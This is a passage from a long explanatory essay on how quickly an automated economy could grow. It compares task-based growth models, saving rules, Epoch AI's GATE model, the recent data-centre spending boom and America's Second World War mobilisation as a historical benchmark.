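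The 19% gain rests on the strong assumption that nothing else changes, which leaves the displaced office workers with nothing to do. If they all took manual jobs and doubled the amount of manual work, the same model would give a gain of 48%, even without any new machines for them to use.

Mobility makes an even larger difference in Binder's example. The table below shows how far output could grow if machines did unlimited amounts of 19 of 20 tasks and people were equally good at every task. The last column uses a formula from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to AI research.

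| Elasticity between tasks | Growth if displaced workers do nothing | Growth if they all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's 20-fold figure assumes an elasticity of zero, which means producers cannot use less of the human task per unit of output. That assumption is more cautious than Jones and Tonetti's. But he is far more optimistic about workers moving between jobs, since at the same elasticity output would not grow at all if none moved.

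The gain in both columns happens only once. Jones and Tonetti point out that growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. They assume this rate is 0.5% a year.

### How quickly the human tasks disappear

In their simulation of the future, Jones and Tonetti let people move to the tasks that remain, but growth is still slow, mainly because machines take over those tasks slowly. To measure the past rate, they had ChatGPT's research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given year. By this measure, American businesses had automated about a third of their tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

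Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. If the true rate of automation was half the measured rate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their evidence for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks is stronger. Studies mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7 for capital and labour, which should be easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Computers' share of income in the business sector has also fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power, as expected when an abundant input can't replace scarce ones.

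They then simulate two futures. If automation continues as before, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If every kind of machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in May 2026, shows a newer version of the fast case in which growth reaches 13%. Even at that rate, output takes more than five years to double.

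If a few tasks always need people, these forecasts change little for a long time. In the slower future, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or never manage the last 3% of tasks. How fast machines take over the other tasks matters much more.

In a 2024 model, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine whether machines will eventually do all human work. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that better technology lets machines do increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, some of it always remains for people. If the brain's finite capacity sets a limit, machines eventually pass it and automate everything. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

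Before that point, wages in Korinek and Suh's model depend on whether automation outpaces investment. If machines become able to do new tasks faster than firms can build the machines, workers become plentiful and their wages can fall. Binder's transition begins this way, with too few machines and many people looking for work. Firms would have good reason to use their robots where the robots added most and to hire people for the other jobs. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar pattern over the long run, in which automation can start quickly but people keep a "fat tail" of tasks that machines could do but that would require too much expensive computing.

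### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when general-purpose robots will arrive. It predicts that they will arrive around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, whereas Jones's slower scenario implies that the robots come in the 2040s or later. The arrival date does explain much of the disagreement, because a robot that could learn any manual job would take over many tasks at once, not 1.7% of them a year, and Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, before any such machine existed. But Binder's calculations assume such machines from the start, so they are not evidence that the machines are coming.

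It also matters which tasks research targets. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at every task by the same proportion. Real firms would concentrate on the tasks holding them back, because automating those would be most profitable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

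The two sides also measure different things. The economy in Jones and Tonetti's model makes a single product, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows the production of robots. Binder's tables treat education and machinery as separate industries, and machine factories buy very little from kindergartens. For some years, GDP could follow a path like Jones and Tonetti's while steel and electricity output followed one like Binder's.

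Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include running a kindergarten class, caring for a dementia patient through the night, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of people for the first three would not delay the construction of a power station, but converting an old factory involves much the same work as that rewiring. If robots could do everything except wiring, the number of electricians would limit how many plants a country could convert or build each year, and training more electricians would do more for growth than building more robots.

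## Saving, prices and the evidence of the data-centre boom

Even if an automated economy had all the robots and electricians it needed, its growth would be limited by how much its owners chose to reinvest. A crew that builds a machine factory could have built houses instead, and the electricity that the factory uses could have cooled those houses.

### Consuming now or growing faster

When capital can reproduce itself in a year or two, saving more soon allows people to consume more. Suppose a one-good economy produces 100 units a year after replacing worn-out capital, and would grow at 0.6 a year if it reinvested everything. If it invests a fifth of its output, it initially consumes 80 units a year and grows at 0.12 a year. If it invests three fifths, it starts at 40 units and grows at 0.36. Consumption is higher with the larger investment share after 2.9 years, and 3.4 times as high after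 eight. If the maximum growth rate were 0.05, closer to what investment earns today, consumption would take 35 years to catch up.

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much a society should save. The rule that economists derive from his work is

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) / elasticity of marginal utility.

The discount rate measures impatience. At 0.10 a year, people value a pleasure one year away about a tenth less than the same pleasure now. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When people consume twice as much, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them at an elasticity of 1 and a quarter as much at an elasticity of 2.

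The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent now with a dollar invested. The invested dollar grows at the maximum growth rate, but each dollar gives less satisfaction later, because people are impatient and will be richer by then. The loss from being richer equals the elasticity multiplied by the growth rate of consumption. People gain from saving more until the two losses add up to the return on investment. Rearranging that condition gives the rule.

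Take a maximum rate of 0.59, Binder's figure after construction lags and resource costs, with a discount rate of 0.10 and an elasticity of 1.5. Growth is then 0.49/1.5, or 0.33 a year. Output doubles every 2.1 years instead of 1.2, and people save a little over half their income. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives almost the same result, a rate of 0.32. The table shows how the doubling time changes with the two assumptions about people:

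| Elasticity of marginal utility | Doubling time in years, discount rate 0.02 | Discount rate 0.10 | Discount rate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Binder reports elasticity estimates from about 1 to 2. In a 2018 survey of more than 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. These numbers are for societies where incomes grow by a few percent a year, so applying them to incomes that double every two years is a large extrapolation. The discount rate is just as uncertain. People who thought a war or another catastrophe might soon destroy their factories would have good reason to consume more now, as in the last column.

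### What saving does to the first doubling

Binder does not use the Ramsey rule in his transition model. He sees no good reason to trust any particular theory of saving in an economy that is changing so fast. Instead he caps investment at a fixed share of GDP and also keeps household consumption from falling below today's level. These are the times at emergency utilisation:

| Highest savings rate allowed | Years until utilities double, no construction lag | Years until they quadruple, no lag | Years until they double, six-month lag | Years until they quadruple, six-month lag |
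|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

With a savings rate of 20% and no lag, the first doubling still takes less than six years. This is a better guide than the 30% case to what would happen if people did not change their habits. American private investment is about 18% of GDP by Binder's own figures, although he describes 30% as roughly today's rate.

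Saving more than about 70% of output does not speed up growth, because the plants that make capital goods cannot use the extra money. If consumption stays at today's level, investment does not pass 60% of output until about the second year, so a 70% limit has no effect until the first doubling is nearly over.

Saving matters more in the second doubling, because by then the economy has the right industries and its growth depends mainly on how much of its output it invests. Without a lag, the second doubling takes 1.4 years if there is no limit on saving, 1.9 years if saving is capped at 50% and 2.8 years if it is capped at 30%.

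Binder also considers a case in which consumption rises at a steady rate. Consumption has to stay flat for the first year, because several industries now sell everything they can spare to households and need time to expand. Even if it then grows rapidly, utilities double in about 3.2 years instead of 2.4. People who wanted a higher standard of living within a few years would therefore delay the transition only moderately.

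### How prices would redirect production

A market has no planner to send steel to machine factories instead of apartment blocks. Buyers would have to outbid each other for it.

A machine might cost $100,000 to make, lose a tenth of its value each year and, with robots to run it, earn $60,000 a year. At an interest rate of 6%, those earnings are worth 60,000/(0.06 + 0.10), or $375,000. While machines are scarce, buyers would bid the price up towards that figure, and toolmakers would earn almost four times their costs. They could use the profit to build more tool plants and outbid others for steel and construction workers. As supply grew, the price would fall back towards $100,000. At that price, borrowers could pay 50% interest and still break even, so competition for loans would push interest rates up. Machine prices would therefore rise first, and interest rates would stay high after machine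 prices had fallen.

High interest rates would also move construction crews from houses to factories. Ignoring wear, a house that brings in $20,000 a year after costs is worth $333,000 at an interest rate of 6% but only $40,000 at 50%. Few developers would build houses worth so little. The planner in Binder's model likewise stops adding houses and shops.

A market-led shift would be less orderly. Many families could not move house, and sound firms might go bankrupt when they had to renew old loans. Governments could respond by capping interest rates or rationing materials, as they did in wartime. If they capped prices without directing materials to the right plants, toolmakers would lose the profits that pay for expansion.

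### Whether anyone could afford the output

Some readers of Binder's series object that robots would drive down wages, so people could not afford what the new factories made. If firms expected this, they would not build the factories.

But orders for machines are also demand. In the invented economy from the background section, households spend $1,000 billion a year and firms invest $250 billion. Suppose robots reduce wages by $400 billion and raise owners' profits by the same amount. If workers buy $400 billion less and owners order $400 billion more machinery and buildings, total spending is still $1,250 billion, but some of it moves from businesses such as restaurants to businesses such as toolmakers.

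Total spending would fall only if owners kept the money idle, and they would have little reason to while a new machine paid for itself in two years. They might if they lost confidence that later buyers would appear, since every chain of factories supplying other factories depends on somebody wanting the eventual product. The eventual goal could be the owners' own future consumption, computing, weapons or greater wealth.

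The objection is stronger against Binder's assumption that households keep consuming as much as they do now. If wages collapsed, households could maintain their consumption only by owning shares in the robots or receiving money from taxes on those who did. Without either, consumption would fall and leave more steel and power for investment, so the economy would grow faster while most people became poorer. Falling wages could more plausibly slow growth through unpaid debts. If millions of people stopped paying their mortgages just as interest rates rose, bank failures could cut off credit to the builders of new factories.

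### Competition and high saving

The Ramsey rule describes one planner who decides for everyone. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that rivalry between countries would push saving higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year and one saved everything while the other saved half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. By the same arithmetic, it would produce more than seven times as much after five, a gap that a government afraid of its rival would find hard to accept.

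A similar process can work among investors without anyone feeling threatened. Suppose half of all capital belongs to people who reinvest 90% of their income and half to people who reinvest 30%, and capital earns 60% a year. After five years the first group owns 86% of the capital, and the average savings rate has risen from 60% to 81%, although nobody has changed their habits.

This makes high saving plausible after the first few years, but it explains a fast start less well, because differences in ownership would have had little time to build up. Governments could also tax reinvested profits, or agree with their rivals to grow more slowly. Intense rivalry raises the risk of war, and that risk makes people discount the future more heavily. But a state that wanted growth badly enough could force its people to save, as the Soviet Union did under Stalin.

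### Epoch AI's GATE model

Binder takes automation and saving as given, whereas the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates both. In the model, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research on chips and software. More computing lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and so pays for more computing. The planner weighs present against future consumption as in the Ramsey rule, with a discount rate of 0.05 and an elasticity of 1.45. Combined with Binder's maximum rate of 0.59, those values would give growth of 0.37.

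GATE allows for the difficulty of building quickly by making fast investment wasteful. Adding an amount *I* of ordinary capital to an existing stock *K* costs

*I* + *aI*²/(2*K*),

where *a* is one year by default. An economy that wants 10% more capital within a year pays 5% more than the capital is worth, and one that wants to double its capital pays 50% more. Epoch AI writes that if investors spent as much in a year as the whole existing stock was worth, they would lose about 70% of the money. Its own equation gives a much smaller loss. About 73% of the money would become capital and 27% would be lost.

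Applied to Binder's rate of 0.79, and ignoring wear, this cost would reduce growth to about 0.61. In Binder's calculation, half-year lags on both buildings and equipment reduce it to 0.58, so the two approaches give similar results for an economy that is already growing fast, but not for the start of the shift. GATE begins with world output of $110 trillion a year and capital worth $450 trillion. If the world suddenly invested 60% of its output, the investment would equal only 15% of the capital stock, and the equation implies that about 6% of the money would be wasted. In Binder's model, investment cannot reach 60% of output until about the second year, because the economy makes too few machines. GATE has only one kind of ordinary output, so production can switch from haircuts to lathes at a small extra cost. It is therefore a poor guide to how long the change of industries would take.

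Computing hardware is harder to expand in GATE because the waste rises much more steeply with the pace of investment and the timescale is two years instead of one. Epoch AI justifies this by the complexity of chipmaking, which depends on specialised lithography machines, packaging and chemicals. It cites a study of 635 chip plants begun between 1990 and 2020, which found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region.

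With its default settings, GATE produces world growth of 23% in 2027. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who discuss the model in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of that at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that society could overcome so many obstacles within two years, and gave the housing stock and clinical trials as examples. Benzell pointed out that world output also includes the work of people who dig ore by hand. Sudden investment adds little cost in GATE, which supports their doubts, at least about the date.

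Benzell and Fradkin also criticise how GATE handles automation. An S-shaped curve sets the share of tasks that AI can do with a given amount of computing, and they see little evidence for its shape. The model also uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, even tasks as different as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE also has no prices, wages or interest rates, and that its planner coordinates investment that rival companies would make separately. The model therefore cannot show how a market would redirect production, but the data-centre boom offers some direct evidence.

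### What the cloud companies have spent

Since 2023 a few companies have been buying one kind of capital, data centres, as fast as they can. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, doubling about every 2.4 years. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026.

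Company plans in October 2026 point to a similar total. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes xAI. These add up to as much as $828 billion. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported expected spending of $745 billion for the year.

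American GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so spending of $800 billion is about 2.5% of GDP, compared with about 1.3% in 2025, though some of the money goes to data centres and chip factories in other countries. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that finishing 183 gigawatts of American data centres by 2032, along with work on later projects, would cost $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of GDP than the country spent in its canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. The companies have not yet reached that share.

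Spending has also grown faster than the amount of equipment, because prices have risen. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that spending by nine American and Chinese companies will rise by 106% to $957 billion in 2026, and then by more than half to over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The increase is partly due to higher component prices. If prices rose by a fifth, for example, doubling the budget would buy only two thirds more equipment.

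### Who pays for it

At first the companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. In 2026 their combined capital spending will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. In the third quarter, four of the five companies on Quiroz-Gutierrez's list, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital than their operations brought in.

The large cloud companies are borrowing the difference. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). They also raise money through leases, joint ventures and private loans, which let outside investors own data centres that the cloud companies rent. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that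 these arrangements can also hide how much debt depends on a few tenants. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one market could more easily spread to others.

Unlike Binder's planner, real companies have to persuade lenders, whose confidence can change within days. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. In a transition to full automation, returns would be much higher and easier to see, which should make lenders more willing. But they would have to make the first large loans before most of those returns had arrived.

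### Whether data centres are displacing other investment

If AI companies compete for a limited supply of savings, interest rates should rise and other borrowers should drop out. The economist Paul Krugman believes this is happening. In *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (2026), he reports that the rate on a standard American mortgage rose from about 6% before the Iran war to almost 7.3% by early October. The increase adds $431 to the monthly payment on a $500,000 loan. He considers the AI boom the most likely main cause and the war a trigger.

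The cause is uncertain. A week earlier, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026), Krugman wrote that people whose analysis he respects disagreed about it and that he still had some doubts. The Bank of England says only that AI investment "may be contributing" to higher real interest rates around the world. It attributes the rise in British government bond yields mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher official rates.

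The evidence that other investment has suffered is more direct. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), Krugman shows that American business investment in information technology and software has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen as a share. Construction of data centres has also risen, while construction of houses, offices and factories has fallen. The timing is consistent with displacement but does not prove it, since offices left empty after the pandemic would have discouraged new ones anyway.

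During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment also rose. Krugman attributes this to heavy foreign investment in the United States at the time, and he finds no such inflow today. A worldwide transition would have no outside lender, so the data-centre boom is the better guide.

Higher interest rates have done little to slow data centres, which Krugman attributes to how quickly chips lose their value. GATE assumes that computing hardware wears out at 30% a year. If interest rates rise from 5% to 8%, the yearly cost of owning a dollar of chips rises from 35 to 38 cents, or by 9%. For a building that loses 3% a year, the cost rises from 8 to 11 cents, or by 38%. A transition to automated growth would create the same bias towards short-lived assets. Investors would favour machine tools over houses, which would help the transition, but also over power stations and transmission lines,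 which it would need.

Data centres can also take resources from buildings that a transition would require, such as factories. If this is happening, as Krugman believes, the boom is moving part of the economy away from the mix that would let it grow fastest. Investors also sometimes choose badly. Meta spent $80 billion on virtual worlds before largely abandoning the project.

### Memory and packaging

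The same competition occurs over physical goods such as chips. AI servers need a lot of memory, and their buyers have bid up its price so much that, according to Krugman, it has hurt carmakers and PC makers. Cars and PCs use ordinary memory, but manufacturers can use the same plants to supply either market, and they sell to whoever pays more.

This is what price-led reallocation should look like at first. Existing output goes to the buyers with the most to gain, while others pay more or do without. Total supply grows later, because a new chip plant takes about two years to build. The 2023 shortage of capacity to package AI chips followed the same course, and packaging and memory were still holding back data centres in November 2026. Packaging capacity had grown, but so had orders, so high prices determined who got the chips but did not remove the bottleneck. Memory makers, like turbine makers,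 have reason to be cautious about expanding, because new plants could stand idle if the AI boom ended.

### How small the boom is beside the modelled shift

Spending by the large cloud companies rose by a little over one percentage point of GDP in the year it grew fastest. In Binder's model, investment rises from about a fifth of GDP to more than 60% by the second year, or roughly 20 points a year, which is more than 15 times as fast. The gap is wider if other investment has shrunk to make room for data centres, because the country's total savings rate has then risen by less than one point.

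Interest rates are also far below what automated growth could support. American mortgage rates have risen by 1.3 percentage points, only partly because of AI. An economy whose capital could reproduce itself in under two years could support interest rates of 40% or more.

Spending on data centres would have to double four more times to rise from 2.5% of GDP to 40%. That would take four years at the pace of 2026, and nearly ten at the average pace from 2020 to 2025. Budgets can evidently double within a year, so investors' willingness to move money need not be the slowest part of a transition. But each doubling would have to draw on a much larger part of the economy than the last. The cloud companies have so far relied on high profits, willing lenders and imported chips, and a shift on the modelled scale would soon need more than these could supply.

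## The United States in the Second World War

When the United States armed for the Second World War, it redirected its economy almost as fast as Binder's transition model requires. Military spending rose from 17.8% of GDP in fiscal year 1942 to 37.0% in 1943, an increase of 19 percentage points. In the model, investment rises by roughly 20 points a year.

The dollar figures below come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables*, and the shares of the labour force come from the Independent Institute, an American think tank. Fiscal years ended in June, so fiscal 1943 began in July 1942.

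| Fiscal year | Military spending ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Labour force in military and defence work | Labour force in other work | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 82.4% | 15.7% |
| 1941 | 6.4 | 5.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 12.0% |
| 1942 | 25.7 | 17.8% | 25.7% | 67.3% | 7.0% |
| 1943 | 66.7 | 37.0% | 39.4% | 57.6% | 3.0% |
| 1944 | 79.1 | 37.9% | 40.3% | 58.4% | 1.3% |

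In a history of the wartime economy, Christopher Tassava gives a lower share of GDP for 1943 (32%), apparently because he compares fiscal-year spending with calendar-year GDP. Some of the money went to soldiers' wages, food and clothing, so what factories made changed less than spending did.

### Idle workers and diverted ones

Between 1940 and 1944, the share of the labour force in military and defence work rose by 38.5 percentage points. Lower unemployment accounts for 14.4 of those points, and a fall in the share doing other work accounts for the remaining 24. But fewer people left other jobs than these shares suggest, because the labour force also grew. By Tassava's figures, civilian employment rose by 7 million between 1940 and 1943, about as much as unemployment fell. People who had not been looking for work, many of them women, in effect replaced those who joined the armed forces.

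Total output rose enough to supply most of the weapons. Real gross national product, a measure close to GDP, grew by 93% between 1939 and 1944, according to Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. War production rose from 2% of output to about 40%. On those figures, all other production also grew, by about 18%. Private investment fell, but Rockoff (2025) reports in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* that real household consumption stayed above its 1940 level throughout the war, dipping in 1942 and then rising every year. Binder's assumption that consumption can stay level during a rapid shift therefore has a precedent, though in an economy that began with millions of people out of work.

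These figures are uncertain because price controls and rationing distorted consumer prices, and nobody knew how to compare the price of a new bomber with that of an old one. The economist Simon Kuznets thought that new munitions plants were much less efficient than established industries. His estimate of real war production in 1943 was about 40% below the government's (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, *The Paradox of Planning*, 1996).

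The date when idle capacity ran out is also uncertain. The economists Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn judge that none was left by 1941, although official unemployment was still 9.9% that year. Either way, most of the weapons were made later. Barely 5% of real defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war came before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, according to Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*.

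### Which industries grew

The Federal Reserve's production indexes, which Tassava and Losman and colleagues reproduce, set output in 1939 at 100.

| Industry | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 423 | 2,167 | 3,803 | 2,033 |
| Aircraft | 630 | 1,706 | 2,842 | 2,805 |
| Shipbuilding | 375 | 1,091 | 1,815 | 1,710 |
| Aluminium | 189 | 318 | 561 | 474 |
| Industrial chemicals | 175 | 238 | 306 | 337 |
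| Steel | 171 | 190 | 202 | 197 |
| Clothing | 112 | 104 | 100 | 95 |

Aircraft output, which started very small, doubled about every ten months between 1939 and 1943. Steel output, which was already large, took four years to double. Binder's model has the same pattern, except that metals are among its fast-growing industries. Steel is an imperfect test because by late 1943 the mills could make more than customers ordered. The aircraft figures are also approximate. By 1944 statisticians estimated more than half of the overall index by multiplying hours worked by assumed gains in productivity.

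### Aircraft and the factories that made them

The Institute for National Strategic Studies (1996), part of the American military's National Defense University, reports that the United States made 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944. Over roughly the same period, factory space for aircraft grew from 13 million square feet to more than 167 million. Aircraft numbers rose 16-fold and factory space 13-fold, so most of the increase in production came from adding factory space. The average aircraft was also larger and more complex in 1944 than in 1939.

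Productivity rose too. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses monthly reports from aircraft plants to show that working hours and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold after January 1942, while the number of aircraft produced grew 3.5-fold. Before the war, firms built each aircraft to the customer's specifications, almost by hand. They doubted that car-factory methods would work for a product with hundreds of thousands of parts. The armed forces made mass production easier by agreeing to buy standard models, which separate centres then modified.

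The plant records also show that floor space came into use about nine months after the spending on buildings. Binder assumes an average lag of about four to six months. If an automated economy built no faster than wartime America, his first doubling of electricity would take about five years instead of four.

Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion, or about 5% of GDP, in 1942. The Institute for National Strategic Studies stresses that this construction took scarce materials, machinery and workers away from current weapons production. Construction spending began to fall after the third quarter of 1942, a little over a year before the mobilisation peaked in November 1943. The country roughly followed the optimal path in the turnpike theorem, expanding capacity first and concentrating on the final product later.

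Private firms were reluctant to pay for the plants because many feared having too much capacity when the war ended. The government removed most of the risk by paying for plants and machinery and letting companies operate them. Critics accused Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, of expanding too slowly before the war. Once government contracts offered it good profits at little risk, it tripled production between 1941 and 1943.

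### Cars, machine tools and rubber

Carmakers had factories and skilled workers that the armed forces needed, but in 1940 and 1941 they resisted converting to military production because competitors might take their customers. In 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed that the big companies make aircraft, but their executives rejected the idea. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and the companies fully converted that year. According to Tassava, they did not contribute substantially to aircraft production until 1943.

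Conversion time depended on the product. The army could buy trucks straight from existing production lines. Tanks needed more new equipment, but annual tank output still rose from 309 in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943. Changing models can be slow even within one firm. Rockoff, drawing on Field's work, notes that Ford's output fell from 1.55 million cars to 400,000 in a year when it replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927.

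Machine tools ran short before anything else. Field writes that they were almost the only goods rationed in December 1941, when military spending was still a small fraction of its later level. Firms had to equip their workshops before they could make weapons, so orders for machine tools rose ahead of orders for steel or copper. The same would happen in an automated transition, except that demand for machine tools would keep growing, whereas in the war it fell once factories were equipped.

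The rubber shortage was different, because the United States grew almost no rubber. By April 1942 Japan had cut off nearly all supplies of natural rubber, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Officials had foreseen the danger and could have built up larger stocks or produced more synthetic rubber beforehand. German chemists had developed the type of synthetic rubber that the government later chose in the late 1920s, and an American company had made a tyre from another type in 1934. Building the industry from almost nothing still took four years, according to Denain and Rivière, even though the need was urgent and public money was ample. This is longer than the one or two years that a missing component might plausibly add to Binder's transition. Other materials that need a whole new chain of chemical plants could cause similar delays, particularly if nobody starts building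 until the supply has stopped.

### The feasibility dispute

After Pearl Harbor, the armed forces ordered more than the economy could make. Too many orders can reduce output as well as delay it. Suppose the navy orders 100 ships when there is steel for 70. If every shipyard gets a share of the steel, many hulls stand half finished and tie up steel, workers and space. The navy would get more ships sooner by ordering only 70.

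Kuznets identified the problem in a memo in March 1942. Two months earlier, economists at the Commerce Department had produced the first estimate of gross national product, partly to judge how far the economy could switch to making other things. President Roosevelt had proposed a defence budget of $56 billion for 1943, according to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*, and the military wanted more. Donald Nelson, who headed the War Production Board, argued that all-out weapons production in 1943 would damage the country's ability to keep producing afterwards. Late in 1942, he persuaded the services to reduce their plans.

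The economists were right to be cautious, but they were sometimes wrong. In 1940 Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft, and Kuznets and his colleague Robert Nathan estimated that the country lacked the capacity to meet it. American factories made almost twice that number in 1944 alone. Forecasts of what an economy can produce are useful for spotting plans that conflict with each other, but they can badly underestimate the output of an industry that is about to change its methods.

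### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board also had to decide who got scarce materials. At first, officials gave each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. But no official wanted to delay a weapon, so almost every order got the top rating, and having it no longer ensured that an order would be filled first. The government created higher ratings, but too many orders got those as well.

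The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this ranking with fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. Seven agencies, including the army and navy, told the War Production Board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed numbered shares to their suppliers, and mills accepted orders only with a valid number. In the fourth quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of ordinary carbon steel, while mills expected to make 15.4 million. The board granted the agencies about 17 million.

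Many historians credit the plan with rescuing the war effort. The journalist Eliot Janeway made the best-known case, pointing out that munitions production rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. Losman and colleagues also consider the plan workable and say it solved most materials problems by the end of 1943.

Monthly figures make this hard to believe. The board announced the plan in November 1942 but did not make it compulsory until July 1943, partly because it struggled to find qualified staff. By then, munitions output had reached 86% of its wartime peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested each kind of munition for changes in its growth rate. Most sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition sped up again between those dates, in February 1943, before even a trial of the plan had begun. A separate regression found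 no statistically significant effect of the plan, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one.

The metals were also less scarce by the time rationing began. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October 1943 and steel in March 1944, and each then fell because customers ordered less. Contractors left some of their allotments unused. Output per hour at the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose by about 12% between the plan's compulsory start and the peak of production. The plan could have contributed at most this much there, and longer production runs probably explain much of the gain.

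Landon-Lane and Rockoff instead compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush. The government offered high prices, which drew firms and workers into war production. Output came later because factories took time to build. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942.

The dates are convincing evidence that this particular plan did little for total output, but not that markets could have managed without controls. In 1942 the government had already restricted civilian construction and banned many civilian uses of metals, and its contracts covered most firms' costs plus a fee. The episode suggests that in an automated transition, investors could move quickly without a detailed central plan but might need a buyer willing to bear the risk of building too much.

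### How much demand speeds up production

To help forecast robot production, Denain and Rivière compare how fast output of several products grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubles in a year. The last column converts the multipliers from after the rise into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after (months) |
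|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 |

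First-person-view drones carry a camera that lets the pilot steer from the drone's viewpoint. The table's figure for them, 32% growth a year, looks too low. Denain and Rivière also write that production went from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, and it could not have risen that much in a few years at that rate. The row may therefore describe drones more broadly.

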